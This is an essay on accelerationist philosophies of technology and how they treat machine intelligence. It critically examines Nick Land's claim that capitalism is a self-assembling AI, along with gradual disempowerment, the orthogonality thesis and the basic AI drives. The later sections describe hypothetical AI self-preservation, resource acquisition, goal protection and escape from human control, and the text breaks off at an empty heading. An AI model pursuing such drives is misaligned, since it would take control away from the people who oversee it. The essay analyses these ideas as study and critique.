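# Accelerationist philosophies of technology and their treatment of machine intelligence

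## What accelerationism is and where it came from

Accelerationism is a family of philosophies whose adherents believe that people should intensify the processes by which technology and capitalism transform society, or that nobody can halt those processes. The idea goes back to Karl Marx and to French philosophy of the 1970s. In the 1990s, a group at the University of Warwick connected it to computers and machine intelligence, and from 2008 a handful of bloggers debated it under its present name. Since then, socialists who want to automate work, opponents of democracy, and engineers who want to build AI as quickly as possible have all adopted the term.

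Accelerationists disagree about most things, including what machine intelligence is for. Some want it to serve human beings or extend human reason, while others would let it replace humanity. In *Nowhere Fast* (2023), the theory blogger Xenogothic complained that most people don't know what accelerationism claims, including many self-described accelerationists. This is partly because the word began as a critic's label and its targets later adopted it.

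### From Marx to Lyotard

The oldest text that accelerationists regularly claim is the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages in the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks from 1857 and 1858. Maya B. Kronic and Armen Avanessian, who edited *#Accelerate: The Accelerationist Reader* (2014), call it his most openly accelerationist writing. Marx argues that a craftsman supplies the skill when he uses a tool, whereas in an automatic factory the skill is built into the machine, and the worker watches over it and steps in when something goes wrong. The knowledge in the machine comes from science and from society at large. Marx concludes that this shared knowledge, which he calls the "general intellect", becomes a productive force in its own right and in time the main one.

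Hours of labour then account for less and less of what a factory makes, yet capitalism still measures wealth by them. Marx expected this contradiction to break capitalism. He also held that machinery would remain useful after it stopped being capital, and later accelerationists split on this point. The left wing agrees with him, but Nick Land, the English philosopher at the centre of the right wing, told Andy Beckett of *The Guardian* in 2017 that it was "a deep theoretical error" to think self-propelling technology could be separated from capitalism.

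Marx does not call for speeding up capitalism in the Fragment. He came closer in an 1848 speech, where he backed free trade because he thought it would push class conflict to its extreme and so hasten revolution. Even there he was choosing between two trade policies, and the later strategy of accelerating capitalism goes much further.

That strategy took shape in France. Benjamin Noys, a critical theorist at the University of Chichester, opposes accelerationism, but his *Malign Velocities* (2014) gives a clear account of the French texts and quotes them at length. It traces the strategy's first explicit statement to three books of the early to mid-1970s. The first is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari.

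Deleuze and Guattari's central term is deterritorialization, the loosening of people, goods and ideas from fixed social arrangements. It happens when a villager leaves the family plot to sell her labour in a city, or when a craft becomes a commodity. Deleuze and Guattari thought that earlier societies held such movements in check and that capitalism was unique in releasing them. They also thought that capitalism always ties down again part of what it has loosened, above all in the family, and they called this reterritorialization. Mark Fisher, a British cultural critic who belonged to the Warwick group, illustrated it in *Frankensteinian surgeon of the cities* (2008), a post on his blog k-punk, with the example of genetic engineering laboratories standing next to lovingly rebuilt nineteenth-century village greens.

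In the famous passage, Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary. A country could withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do, but they dismiss that as a revival of fascist economics. Or it could go further into the movement of the market and "accelerate the process". They took the phrase from Friedrich Nietzsche, who had used it about the levelling of European man into a uniform type.

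The passage is a weak basis for a doctrine because it is a series of questions with a "perhaps" in the middle. Noys grants that it is one extreme moment in a book that offers other routes. He also insists that Deleuze and Guattari wanted to dissolve capitalism, not strengthen it. In their later book *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), they warned against tearing down every fixed structure too fast.

Jean-François Lyotard complained that Deleuze and Guattari had not gone far enough, because they still imagined desire as a force outside capitalism that a rebel could draw on. In *Libidinal Economy* (1974), he argued that the only desire available is the desire that circulates within capitalism. In a notorious passage, he applied this argument to the English poor who went into the mines and factories, writing that they "enjoyed it", including the ruin of their bodies and the break-up of their villages.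 The passage is a provocation and includes no testimony from the workers themselves. Lyotard lost most of his friends on the left over it, and he later called the work his "evil book".

Jean Baudrillard, in *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976), then accused all three of nostalgia for desire and argued that only death could overturn the system. Noys sees the exchange as a spiral in which each writer accuses the others of clinging to some point of escape from capital, until nobody can tell a radical strategy from capital's own. The left's main objection to accelerationism is still that the two cannot be told apart. Fisher made the narrower objection that acceleration need not lead anywhere new, because capitalism recycles the traditions it destroys. He thought Deleuze and Guattari had understood capitalism better than Lyotard because they accounted for this recycling, which they called reterritorialization.

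### The Warwick group

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) brought these ideas to English-speaking readers in a stranger form. It gathered at Warwick in the mid-1990s around Sadie Plant, a theorist who wrote on women and digital technology. Land, a lecturer in philosophy at Warwick since 1987, took over after Plant left the university. Fisher was among the graduate students. The group read Deleuze and Guattari alongside cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* and the fast, sample-heavy dance music called jungle. It was never quite an official body, and Warwick later denied any connection with it. After Land resigned in 1998, the members carried on from a flat in nearby Leamington Spa. The group faded out in the early 2000s, when Land suffered a breakdown and withdrew from public view.

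Land kept deterritorialization and dropped its counterpart, reterritorialization. In his version, capitalism only loosens existing structures, at an increasing pace, because it is itself a kind of artificial intelligence assembling itself, and human beings are a stage in that process. Monoskop's reference page *Accelerationism* dates the main texts "Circuitries" to 1992 and "Cyberpositive", which Land wrote with Plant, to 1994. Land first presented "Meltdown" in May 1994 at Virtual Futures, a conference at Warwick. Its best-known line is "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The group also popularized the word hyperstition, which means a fiction or belief that helps to make itself real.

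These writings deliberately blend philosophy with science fiction, a form their authors called theory-fiction. They are hard to assess because a reader cannot always tell whether a sentence in "Meltdown" is a forecast, a metaphor or part of the plot, and the text contains no evidence to check it against. Fisher later described the CCRU's outlook as an exuberant anti-politics that celebrated the irrelevance of human agency. Noys, who came across Land's work in the early 1990s while writing a thesis, noticed how well it fitted the British New Right's wish to dissolve the state and called it "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

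### Who coined the word, and when

Noys also gave the tendency its lasting name, though accounts differ on the year. *Accelerated Times?*, a statement by his employer, the University of Chichester, on the public impact of his research, dates the coinage to 2010 and to his book *The Persistence of the Negative*. It also acknowledges that blog debates he took part in had already informed his definition.

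Those debates show that Noys was using the word "accelerationism" by October 2008, before his 2010 book put a definition into print. On 20 October 2008, writing online, he called *Libidinal Economy* the book of accelerationism. Three days later Fisher directed readers of k-punk to "Ben with more on" the topic, misspelling the new word, and agreed with him about Lyotard. Eurozine's author page *Benjamin Noys* lists Noys's 2010 book as forthcoming that September, and the blog Marginal Utility (2010) was already crediting him with the term in June.

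An earlier use of the term may have been lost. An essay in e-flux, an art and theory journal, reconstructs the online conversation from scattered posts and comment threads, some of which survive only in web archives. The reconstruction starts with "Xenoeconomics and Capital Unbound", which Alex Williams, later a leading left-accelerationist, posted in October 2008 at the height of the financial crisis. The word itself had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's science-fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), which Noys had read but says he had forgotten.

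Noys meant the name as a criticism. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. In a passage from his 2010 book, reproduced on Monoskop, Noys describes thinkers who reply that one must crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself. He classes this as a variety of *la politique du pire*, the policy of making things worse so that they will get better. Kronic rejects the description and says that no accelerationist author has ever advocated sharpening capitalism's contradictions in that sense. In their 2014 reader, she and Avanessian defined accelerationism in terms of accelerating capitalism's "uprooting, alienating, decoding, abstractive tendencies". These tendencies loosen old ties, and someone can want more of them without wanting more misery. Read literally, the three French books support Kronic, since none of them sets out a plan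 to immiserate people, but Lyotard's page on the English workers shows why Noys read them as he did.

*A Marxist heresy?* (Cunningham 2015) records how accelerationism went from Noys's term of criticism to a position that people proudly held. Williams, writing in e-flux, credits Noys with coining the term "in a characteristically critical register". Fisher invited Noys to an event on accelerationism at Goldsmiths, in London, in September 2010, and a collection of Land's essays, *Fanged Noumena*, brought the Warwick writings back into print the next year. In 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek published "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", which claimed the word for a socialism comfortable with large-scale technology. The word did not last long on the left, and Srnicek and Williams dropped it from their next book, *Inventing the Future*.

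### Land and neoreaction

By then Land had moved to Shanghai, where he worked as a journalist, and had aligned himself with neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that grew up on blogs. Its best-known writer is the American programmer Curtis Yarvin, who first published as Mencius Moldbug and proposed that states should operate like companies, each under a chief executive. Land's essay series *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) became a core text of the movement. It connects with his earlier work at one point, the claim that democracy and egalitarian policy slow capitalism because elected politicians must please voters who think a few years ahead at most. In his view, a state under a chief executive could leave technology to develop over decades.

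Commentators explain the turn in different ways. Vincent Le, a philosopher who has written several studies of Land, attributes it to the 2008 financial crisis, when the bank bailouts convinced Land that governments could slow capitalism far more than he had supposed. Zack Beauchamp of *Vox* stresses Land's life in China and his admiration for Deng Xiaoping and for Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore. Both explanations can be true. Le's is more damaging to the philosophy because it means that Land gave up his claim that politics was irrelevant to the process.

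Critics object to Land's views on race and religion as well as democracy. In March 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, an online school where Land taught, ended its relationship with him. It cited several tweets in which it said he "espoused intolerant opinions about Muslims and immigrants". His writing has also taken up scientific racism and eugenics. He calls his position "hyper-racism", the idea that people who choose partners of similar status and intelligence will, over generations, form a genetically separate elite. Scholars including the sociologist Roger Burrows have criticised these writings. Beckett reported in 2017 that many accelerationists had distanced themselves from Land over his views on race. Land denies that neoreaction is a movement and distinguishes it from the alt-right, the American far-right current that some writers say he inspired.

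Former allies have also attacked the quality of the thought. Ray Brassier, a philosopher who studied at Warwick and co-edited *Fanged Noumena*, told Beckett that Land had gone from declaring politics dead to "completely old-fashioned, standard reactionary stuff". Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology, thinks that Land's praise of Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore projects onto those cities a shared will to give up politics for productivity. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, traces the problem to Nietzsche, from whom he thinks Land took an aristocratic politics of caste and selection. He adds that the left-accelerationists also drew on Nietzsche but never dealt with the politics that came with his ideas.

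None of this refutes Land's account of capital, which could be right even if his politics are repugnant. But the account is harder to separate from his politics where he uses it to support them, as when he treats equality as merely an obstacle to growth.

### The later variants

One group of bloggers rejected the programmes of both left and right accelerationism. Vincent Garton's essay "Unconditional Accelerationism as Antipraxis" (2017) gave this position its slogan, "antipraxis". "Praxis" is the Marxist word for political action guided by theory, and unconditional accelerationists think that no such action can steer the process. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* gives a reason: people who judge capitalism by old measures of progress overlook how far it has already changed them. The position keeps the inevitability that Land's turn to neoreaction had compromised,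 but it gives its adherents nothing in particular to do.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, came from outside these circles. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author who signs as bayeslord set out its principles in "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), which favours the fastest possible growth of AI, energy use and markets. Noys sees ideas from Land and science fiction in e/acc, and takes its rise as a sign that right-wing accelerationism has outlasted the left-wing version.

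The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. EA took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford, and it first focused on which charities help the poor most for each pound spent. Many of its members later adopted longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral concern today, usually because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Longtermists therefore worry a great deal about existential risk, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002 for the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Many of them count advanced AI among the gravest of these risks and want its developers to be careful, but the founders of e/acc think the danger is this caution.

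Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looked for a position between the two camps in his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023). He called it d/acc, with the "d" standing for "defensive" and "decentralized", among other words. He would speed up technologies such as vaccines and secure software. Neo-Nazi "militant accelerationism", which seeks to bring on social collapse through violence, is a different subject despite the shared name.

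| Variant | Founding text | Goal | Role of machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-accelerationism | Land, "Meltdown" (1994); its politics in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) | Free capitalism from political restraint | The outcome of the process, which leaves humanity behind |
| Left-accelerationism | Srnicek and Williams, "#Accelerate" manifesto (2013) | Develop technology beyond what capitalism allows, for egalitarian ends | A means of automating work and planning the economy; for some allied philosophers, a new bearer of reason |
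| Unconditional accelerationism | Garton, "Unconditional Accelerationism as Antipraxis" (2017) | None, since no politics can steer the process | One product of a process that nobody directs |
| Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | Verdon and bayeslord, "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022) | The fastest possible growth of AI, energy use and markets | The chief engine of growth, and possibly the heir of human minds |
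| d/acc | Buterin, "My techno-optimism" (2023) | Speed up defensive and decentralising technologies ahead of dangerous ones | A powerful aid that people should keep under their own control, and a serious danger if they fail |

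## The argument that capitalism is an artificial intelligence

Nick Land's central thesis is that capitalism and artificial intelligence are a single process. In his account, AI began around 1500, when European navigation, arithmetic and trade started to drive one another forward, and today's computers are a late stage of the same process. He calls this process technocapital.

Land continued to describe capital this way even when he changed his mind about whether to welcome it. Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė* ("The Ecstasy of Acceleration"), follows the idea through thirty years of Land's writing. In a 1988 essay on Immanuel Kant, Land still encouraged a feminist uprising against capital. By the first half of the 1990s, under the influence of Deleuze and Guattari, he had come to support capital. Several of his critics accept much of his description without sharing this approval.

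### The argument in steps

Land prefers images to arguments and never numbers his premises, but one line of reasoning appears in four of his texts: "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown" (1994), both collected in *Fanged Noumena*; "Teleoplexy" (2014), from the reader *#Accelerate*; and *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). It goes roughly as follows.

1. Markets process information. Prices combine what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs, and they direct labour and materials without a central planner.
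2. Profit pays for better machines. Owners put part of their earnings into equipment instead of spending it, so saving and technical progress are two sides of one activity.
3. Better machines enlarge markets. Cheaper goods reach more buyers, and ships, telegraphs and computers let traders put a price on things that nobody could trade before.
4. Larger markets bring more profit, which pays for the next round of machines. This is positive feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction.
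5. Competition turns the loop towards its own growth. A firm that spends its profits on other things falls behind a firm that reinvests them, so growth stops being a means to human ends and becomes the end.
6. A system that takes in information, acts on it and uses the results to increase its own powers is intelligent.

Land concludes that capitalism is an artificial intelligence still assembling itself, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

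Most economists could accept the first four steps. Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1940s that prices carry scattered knowledge, and few would dispute that firms invest their profits. Land's own contribution begins with the claim that growth becomes the purpose. He coined the word "teleoplexy" for this kind of self-directed purpose. Amy Ireland, writing for the publisher Urbanomic, calls his essay "Teleoplexy" the most recent and succinct statement of his accelerationism.

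That claim is also the argument's first weak point. Firms pay dividends, owners buy yachts, and governments tax profits to pay for pensions. Land replies in "Meltdown" that investors can enjoy their wealth only while they obey the rule of maximum profit. This is plausible for a small company in a competitive industry but less so for a monopoly or a state-owned railway. Everything that people consume instead of reinvesting leaves the loop, and Land never estimates how much that is.

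Land also borrows a precedent from biology. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his theory, carbon molecules formed within the crystals' chemistry, gradually took over the copying, and eventually no longer needed the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines could displace biological life in the same way, and Land quotes him at length in "Machinic Desire". Human beings are the clay in this comparison. Cairns-Smith's theory remains unproven. Even if it is right, it shows only that such a takeover can happen, and humans, unlike crystals, have courts, taxes and armies they could use to resist one.

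### An invasion from the future

In "Machinic Desire" Land calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. Twenty years later, "Teleoplexy" gives this claim a meaning that doesn't require time travel. Investors pay now for profits they expect later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, £100 million due in ten years is worth about £39 million now. A company can sell shares on the strength of that expectation and use the money to hire engineers and build the factory. Land writes that values which do not yet exist "acquire a power of command" over the present economy.

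Advertising works similarly. In "Hypervirus", another essay in *Fanged Noumena*, Land points to products sold on the promise of what they will become, and to trends that speed up because people anticipate them. These are commercial examples of what the Warwick group called hyperstition.

A further meaning comes from cybernetics. Land describes drives as steered by "control circuits passing through outcomes yet to come". A thermostat set to 20 degrees works toward a temperature that the room has not reached, but it switches on the heating because of the dial's present setting, not because of the future temperature.

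Both explanations remove the mystery, but they also weaken the thesis. In each case the cause is a present belief or mechanism, and either can be wrong. Investors in the late 1990s paid for a future internet economy, but many of their companies failed before it arrived. Land's thesis requires the stronger claim that the outcome is already fixed, so that all of modern history looks like its assembly, and neither share prices nor thermostats support that claim. Tuomas criticises this part of the theory in particular. He contrasts Land's singularity, the point at which machine intelligence escapes human control, with the threat of climate breakdown, a side of acceleration that he argues Land overlooks or ignores.

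### How fast the loop runs

Positive feedback can be slow. To see how much depends on its strength, let I stand for the capacity of the whole system, in whatever unit one likes, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = kI^p

The left side is the rate of growth. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how far existing capacity helps to produce more. If I starts at 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is I = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)), where t is the time in years. For p = 1 it is the ordinary exponential, I = e^(kt). With k = 0.05, three values of p give these results:

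| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 39 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

All three columns describe a self-reinforcing loop. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. In the first column, the first doubling takes about 17 years and the second about 23. When p equals 1, every doubling takes just under 14 years. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of energy or materials, must intervene by that date.

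After ten years the three columns are still so close that a historian with imperfect data could not tell them apart, although one leads to a modest rise and another to an explosion. The timing also depends heavily on p, since the explosion comes after 200 years when p = 1.1 and after 20 when p = 2. So the dispute about technocapital is largely about the value of p, which Land's philosophy does not supply.

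"Meltdown" does imply a value for p. Land lists thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them halve from 256 years down to 1, and if the halving continued, the dates would converge on 2012. If each threshold marks the same proportional rise in capacity, gaps that shrink this way require p to be above 1. If each one marks a doubling, p is exactly 2. But each date is 2012 minus a power of two, and Land does not say what happened at any threshold or what he was measuring. He also calls the curve "logistic", which normally means one that levels off.

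Twenty years later Land was more careful. In "Teleoplexy" he writes that accelerationism must eventually measure the strength of the process "or disintegrate trying", and he lists reasons why this is hard. Prices mix present worth with speculation, and governments can change the value of the currency used to state them. Statisticians record a home computer or a 3D printer as a consumer good even when its owner uses it to produce things. He also allows that his research programme might reach a negative conclusion. Nobody has carried it out, and attempts to measure how much AI speeds up AI research cover one industry, not capitalism as a whole.

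Without a measurement, readers tend to judge by the news. A columnist for Spike Art Magazine, writing about the flow of money between the chip maker Nvidia and its customer OpenAI, calls "Meltdown" "an accurate description of the present". The money does move in a loop, but such a loop is compatible with every column of the table. It is also compatible with a bubble, and the same columnist calls the American economy a house of cards.

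Land had expected deregulated capitalism to dissolve society in a flood of new technology. In *Escape Velocities*, Williams (2013) argued that Land's engine of innovation had "run dry". He saw "marginally improved consumer gadgetry", political inertia and an economy that sold people the comforts of the past. He concluded that Land had confused speed with acceleration, since capitalism moved quickly but only within fixed limits.

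This was a fair description of the years after the financial crisis, but it has aged badly as a general claim. Private companies have since paid for large language models and the data centres that run them, which are hard to describe as marginal improvements. Williams's point about limits holds up better. A firm may invent almost anything as long as it is profitable, and neither new gadgets nor new models change that.

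He also reports an objection by the philosopher Reza Negarestani, who draws on the mathematician Giuseppe Longo. Computers work in separate steps and round off their measurements, whereas nature is continuous, and in a complex system a tiny rounding error can grow until it changes the whole result. Negarestani infers that a process built on computation cannot produce the runaway that Land describes. This does not follow, because a bank that adds interest once a day also works in steps and rounds to the nearest penny, and the balance still compounds. Rounding does make complex systems hard to predict, but Land accepts this.

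Land's 2017 reply to the left damages his case more than Williams does. He defined capital as nothing more than "the abstract accelerative social factor" and concluded that anything able to sustain acceleration must be capital. Under this definition, a socialist planning office that doubled the rate of invention would count as capital. The claim that only capital accelerates is then true by definition, and no event could refute it. "Teleoplexy" gives a better version of the argument because events could prove it wrong. There Land concedes that a state, a company or the builders of a "friendly AI" might abort the process, and whether anyone can do so is a historical question.

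### Whether the process is an intelligence

Even if the loop exists and is strong, it might be no more intelligent than a forest fire, which also feeds on its own output. Land's last premise is supposed to establish that the loop is intelligent, and Williams's more philosophical criticism bears on this premise. Following Ray Brassier, he argues that Land erases the difference between thinking and being. If thought is just one more process in the world, then everything thinks a little, and calling capital intelligent tells us very little about it. Worse, thinking is subject to standards, since an inference can be valid or invalid in a way that a chemical reaction cannot, and a theory with no room for such standards cannot claim to be correct. Williams thinks Land's writing ends up stimulating its readers without any claim to truth.

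This criticism applies more to the feverish prose of "Meltdown" than to the argument itself. Land could drop the metaphysics and say that capital solves problems, as a chess program does, whether or not it thinks in Brassier's sense. He would then have to explain what problem capital is solving and what counts as solving it.

In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, to try to formalize the thesis that capitalism is an artificial intelligence. In their model, an agent is any rule that takes the history of past observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a rule that takes the same history and the chosen action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. Capital comes in small units, like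 cents. Each unit allows its holder to observe something and do something, and some actions create new units.

People, companies and states that control a block of units are "agents of capital". Carissimo and Korecki give each of them the goal of maximising

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the capital gained now, r₁ the capital gained in the next period, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next gain, and one with γ near 1 is patient.

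Carissimo and Korecki then distinguish two ways of reaching a decision. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell cigarettes on principle acts on a value that, in their view, no number can capture, whereas a recommendation algorithm that picks the video most likely to keep a viewer watching optimises a number. They conclude that capital is artificially intelligent in proportion to how much of it moves by optimisation. This improves on Land's slogan by making the claim a matter of degree, and one could in principle count how many loans, trades and hiring decisions algorithms make. Carissimo and Korecki do not count them, and they leave testing the model against economic crises to later work.

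Their definition of agency is too weak for Land's purposes. A coin qualifies as an agent because its probability of landing heads is one half whatever has happened before. A stone also qualifies, because its only action has a probability of one. In their model, a company differs from a stone by having the goal of accumulation, which they assume but needed to derive or find in data. They call their definition self-referential, admit that maximising capital is ill-defined when the possible actions keep changing, and hold that nobody can attribute intent to what optimisation produces.

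*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, proposes a stricter test, under which an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A mining company passes because it would close its mine if the ore became worthless. Capitalism as a whole does much worse. If burning coal reduced the world's total wealth over a century, no single firm would have a reason to stop, because each would bear only a small part of the loss.

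Carissimo and Korecki observe that most people want peace and a protected environment, yet capital keeps growing through war and pollution, as if it had "a will of its own". They also say that trade and capital grow faster in peacetime. If so, a mind trying to accumulate capital would avoid wars, so the wars are further evidence against a single will.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged at Slate Star Codex, illustrates the problem in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) with a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But any farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so farmers switch off their filters one after another until the profits are gone. Although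 each farmer competently maximises his own profit, the farms as a group maximise nothing and lose the $700,000 a month they could have earned with filters.

Land does not always describe capital as a single will. In "Teleoplexy" he calls it "intrinsically complicated", partly because of the competition within it. He also says that the purpose he sees in capital is indistinguishable from what biologists call teleonomy, the appearance of purpose that natural selection gives to a wing or an eye. This position is defensible, because evolution has no goal and has still produced solutions that no engineer had thought of.

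The comparison with evolution also commits Land to a weaker claim. Evolution has led many species to extinction, but nobody calls it an agent with plans for the planet. If capital resembles evolution, Land can still say that capital discovers things nobody designed and that nobody fully controls it. But he can say only figuratively that "its only purpose is itself" or that it has enemies.

### The same diagnosis without the welcome

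Noys finds a different gap in Land's picture. In *Malign Velocities* he argues that accelerationists imagine labour already fused with the machine, and so overlook the people who still do the work. The gap is fatal if Marx is right that profit comes from living labour, because a capitalism without workers would then have nothing to accumulate. Economists who reject Marx's theory need not agree, but firms still need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers.

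*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI risk researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human beings partly because they could not run without them. A company that starves its workers stops producing, and a government that ruins its taxpayers goes broke. If AI becomes the cheaper way to do nearly every job, companies and governments lose this reason to look after people. Companies could then earn their money from other automated companies, and governments could live off taxes on machines. Oil states are a partial parallel, since a ruler with oil revenue has less reason to bargain with his subjects.

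In their account, the losses also compound across institutions. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence legislation, and the new laws can make it even easier to do without workers. People gradually lose the means to change course, even if no AI system rebels and nobody intends the outcome.

Land had already made the same prediction in "Meltdown": "Capital only retains anthropological characteristics as a symptom of underdevelopment." He treats human involvement as a stage that capital will outgrow. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think the end of that involvement could be an existential catastrophe, and they want governments and researchers to track how much influence people still have and to strengthen it before it is lost. Their argument assumes only that capital is indifferent, not that it is intelligent, so the objections about agency do not refute it.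 It does depend on the forecast that machines will replace human labour almost everywhere and not merely change it, which they support with reasoning and analogies more than with data.

Alexander shares the diagnosis. He takes the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to describe any competition in which people must sacrifice something they value to keep up. Examples include arms races and cuts to safety and wages in a highly competitive industry. Those who make the sacrifice gain an advantage, and the rest must copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone is back where they started, but without what they gave up. He names four things that have limited this process: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three. His essay is a collection of examples, and it underrates coordination, since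 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many fisheries whose users agreed on rules and kept them.

Alexander's remedy is a superintelligence that holds human values and is strong enough to end the competition, a gardener for the whole universe. Land mentions the same idea in "Teleoplexy", where he calls it a "singleton" and treats it as one way the process might fail. The two men expect roughly the same forces to be at work but want opposite outcomes.

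Land's six premises do not include the claim that the outcome is good. Instead, he argues that nobody is in a position to object to it. In "Machinic Desire" he calls the question whether we want capitalism naive, because capitalism has already shaped our wants. In "Meltdown" he adds that only someone free of an infection could judge it from outside. The argument has some merit. Carissimo and Korecki make a similar point about prices, which economists read as a record of people's preferences even though prices also change those preferences. But they draw the opposite lesson, and advise people to look for meaning in friendships, animals and other things that the market has not yet measured.

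Land's argument also undermines his own approval of capital. If capital has shaped human judgment so thoroughly that no judgment can count against it, then none can count in its favour, including his. Yet a person can criticise her upbringing using values it shaped. To recommend the process, Land needs a reason that does not depend on what humans want. He looks for one in the nature of intelligence, which he thinks could never keep serving goals that someone else chose for it.

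## The argument that intelligence sets its own goals

Land believes that a mind will outgrow any goal someone else gave it, which puts him at odds with most people who worry about advanced AI. They generally accept the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom holds that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with" almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to other goals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at finding such means. The thesis takes its name from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other.

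The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence (a machine that exceeds human ability in nearly every domain) whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human morality perfectly and still turn the Earth into paperclips, because knowing what people value is different from valuing it.

### Weak and strong versions of the thesis

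Bostrom claims only that such minds are possible "in principle", not that anyone is likely to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends this claim with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make enormous numbers of paperclips. They would plan in much the same way if they wanted the paperclips for their own sake, so a mind could have both that skill and that goal.

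Yudkowsky also states a stronger version, that the only difficulty in building an agent with a given goal comes from the goal itself. An agent that wanted to factor huge numbers would need a lot of computing power because factoring is hard, but its intelligence would create no further obstacle. People sometimes go further and assume that goals and intelligence are unrelated in practice, so that knowing an AI's abilities does not help predict what it is likely to want.

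These versions need different evidence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes advocates of AI safety for defending the claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then proceeding as if they had shown it to be likely, or even certain. The criticism is fair when the thesis is the only argument offered for AI risk, because a forecast also needs facts about how engineers train these systems, which the thesis does not provide.

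How easily a system's goal can be changed also depends on how the system works. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, distinguishes designing an AI for any chosen goal from designing one that can switch goals while it runs. A chess program that searches ahead can play to lose if someone reverses its scoring rule, but a player who has only memorised winning moves would have to learn the game again to do so.

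Someone who believes in objective moral truths can accept the orthogonality thesis, provided that a mind could know those truths without caring about them. The thesis therefore does not depend on scepticism about morality, although *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, another LessWrong post, derives it from the idea that there is no moral knowledge.

### The basic AI drives

Land and his opponents agree that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would share certain instrumental ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008 and called the shared goals basic AI drives. Land's examples are self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. A paperclip maximiser would have all four, because it would make more paperclips if it stayed switched on, wasted less steel, controlled more mines or invented a better process. It would also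 try to become more intelligent. The blogger Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), finds this part of the argument irrefutable, and observes that anyone who wants to read *Hamlet* has to learn to read.

The drives can dominate an agent's behaviour for a long time. Suppose that an agent that wants paperclips has one factory and ten years, and that each factory can either make a million paperclips in a year or build another factory. If the agent makes paperclips from the start, it ends up with 10 million. If it builds factories for nine years, it has 512 of them, and in the tenth year it makes 512 million paperclips. During those nine years, an observer could not distinguish it from an agent that wanted growth for its own sake. An agent that wanted growth would keep building in the tenth year and finish with 1,024 factories and no paperclips.

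Bostrom and Yudkowsky also stress goal protection, a drive that Land's examples leave out. An agent has reason to protect its final goal because a future self with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. This is a problem for Land's view that the drives are the only real purposes, because an agent with a drive to protect its goal needs some further goal to protect.

### Land's reply

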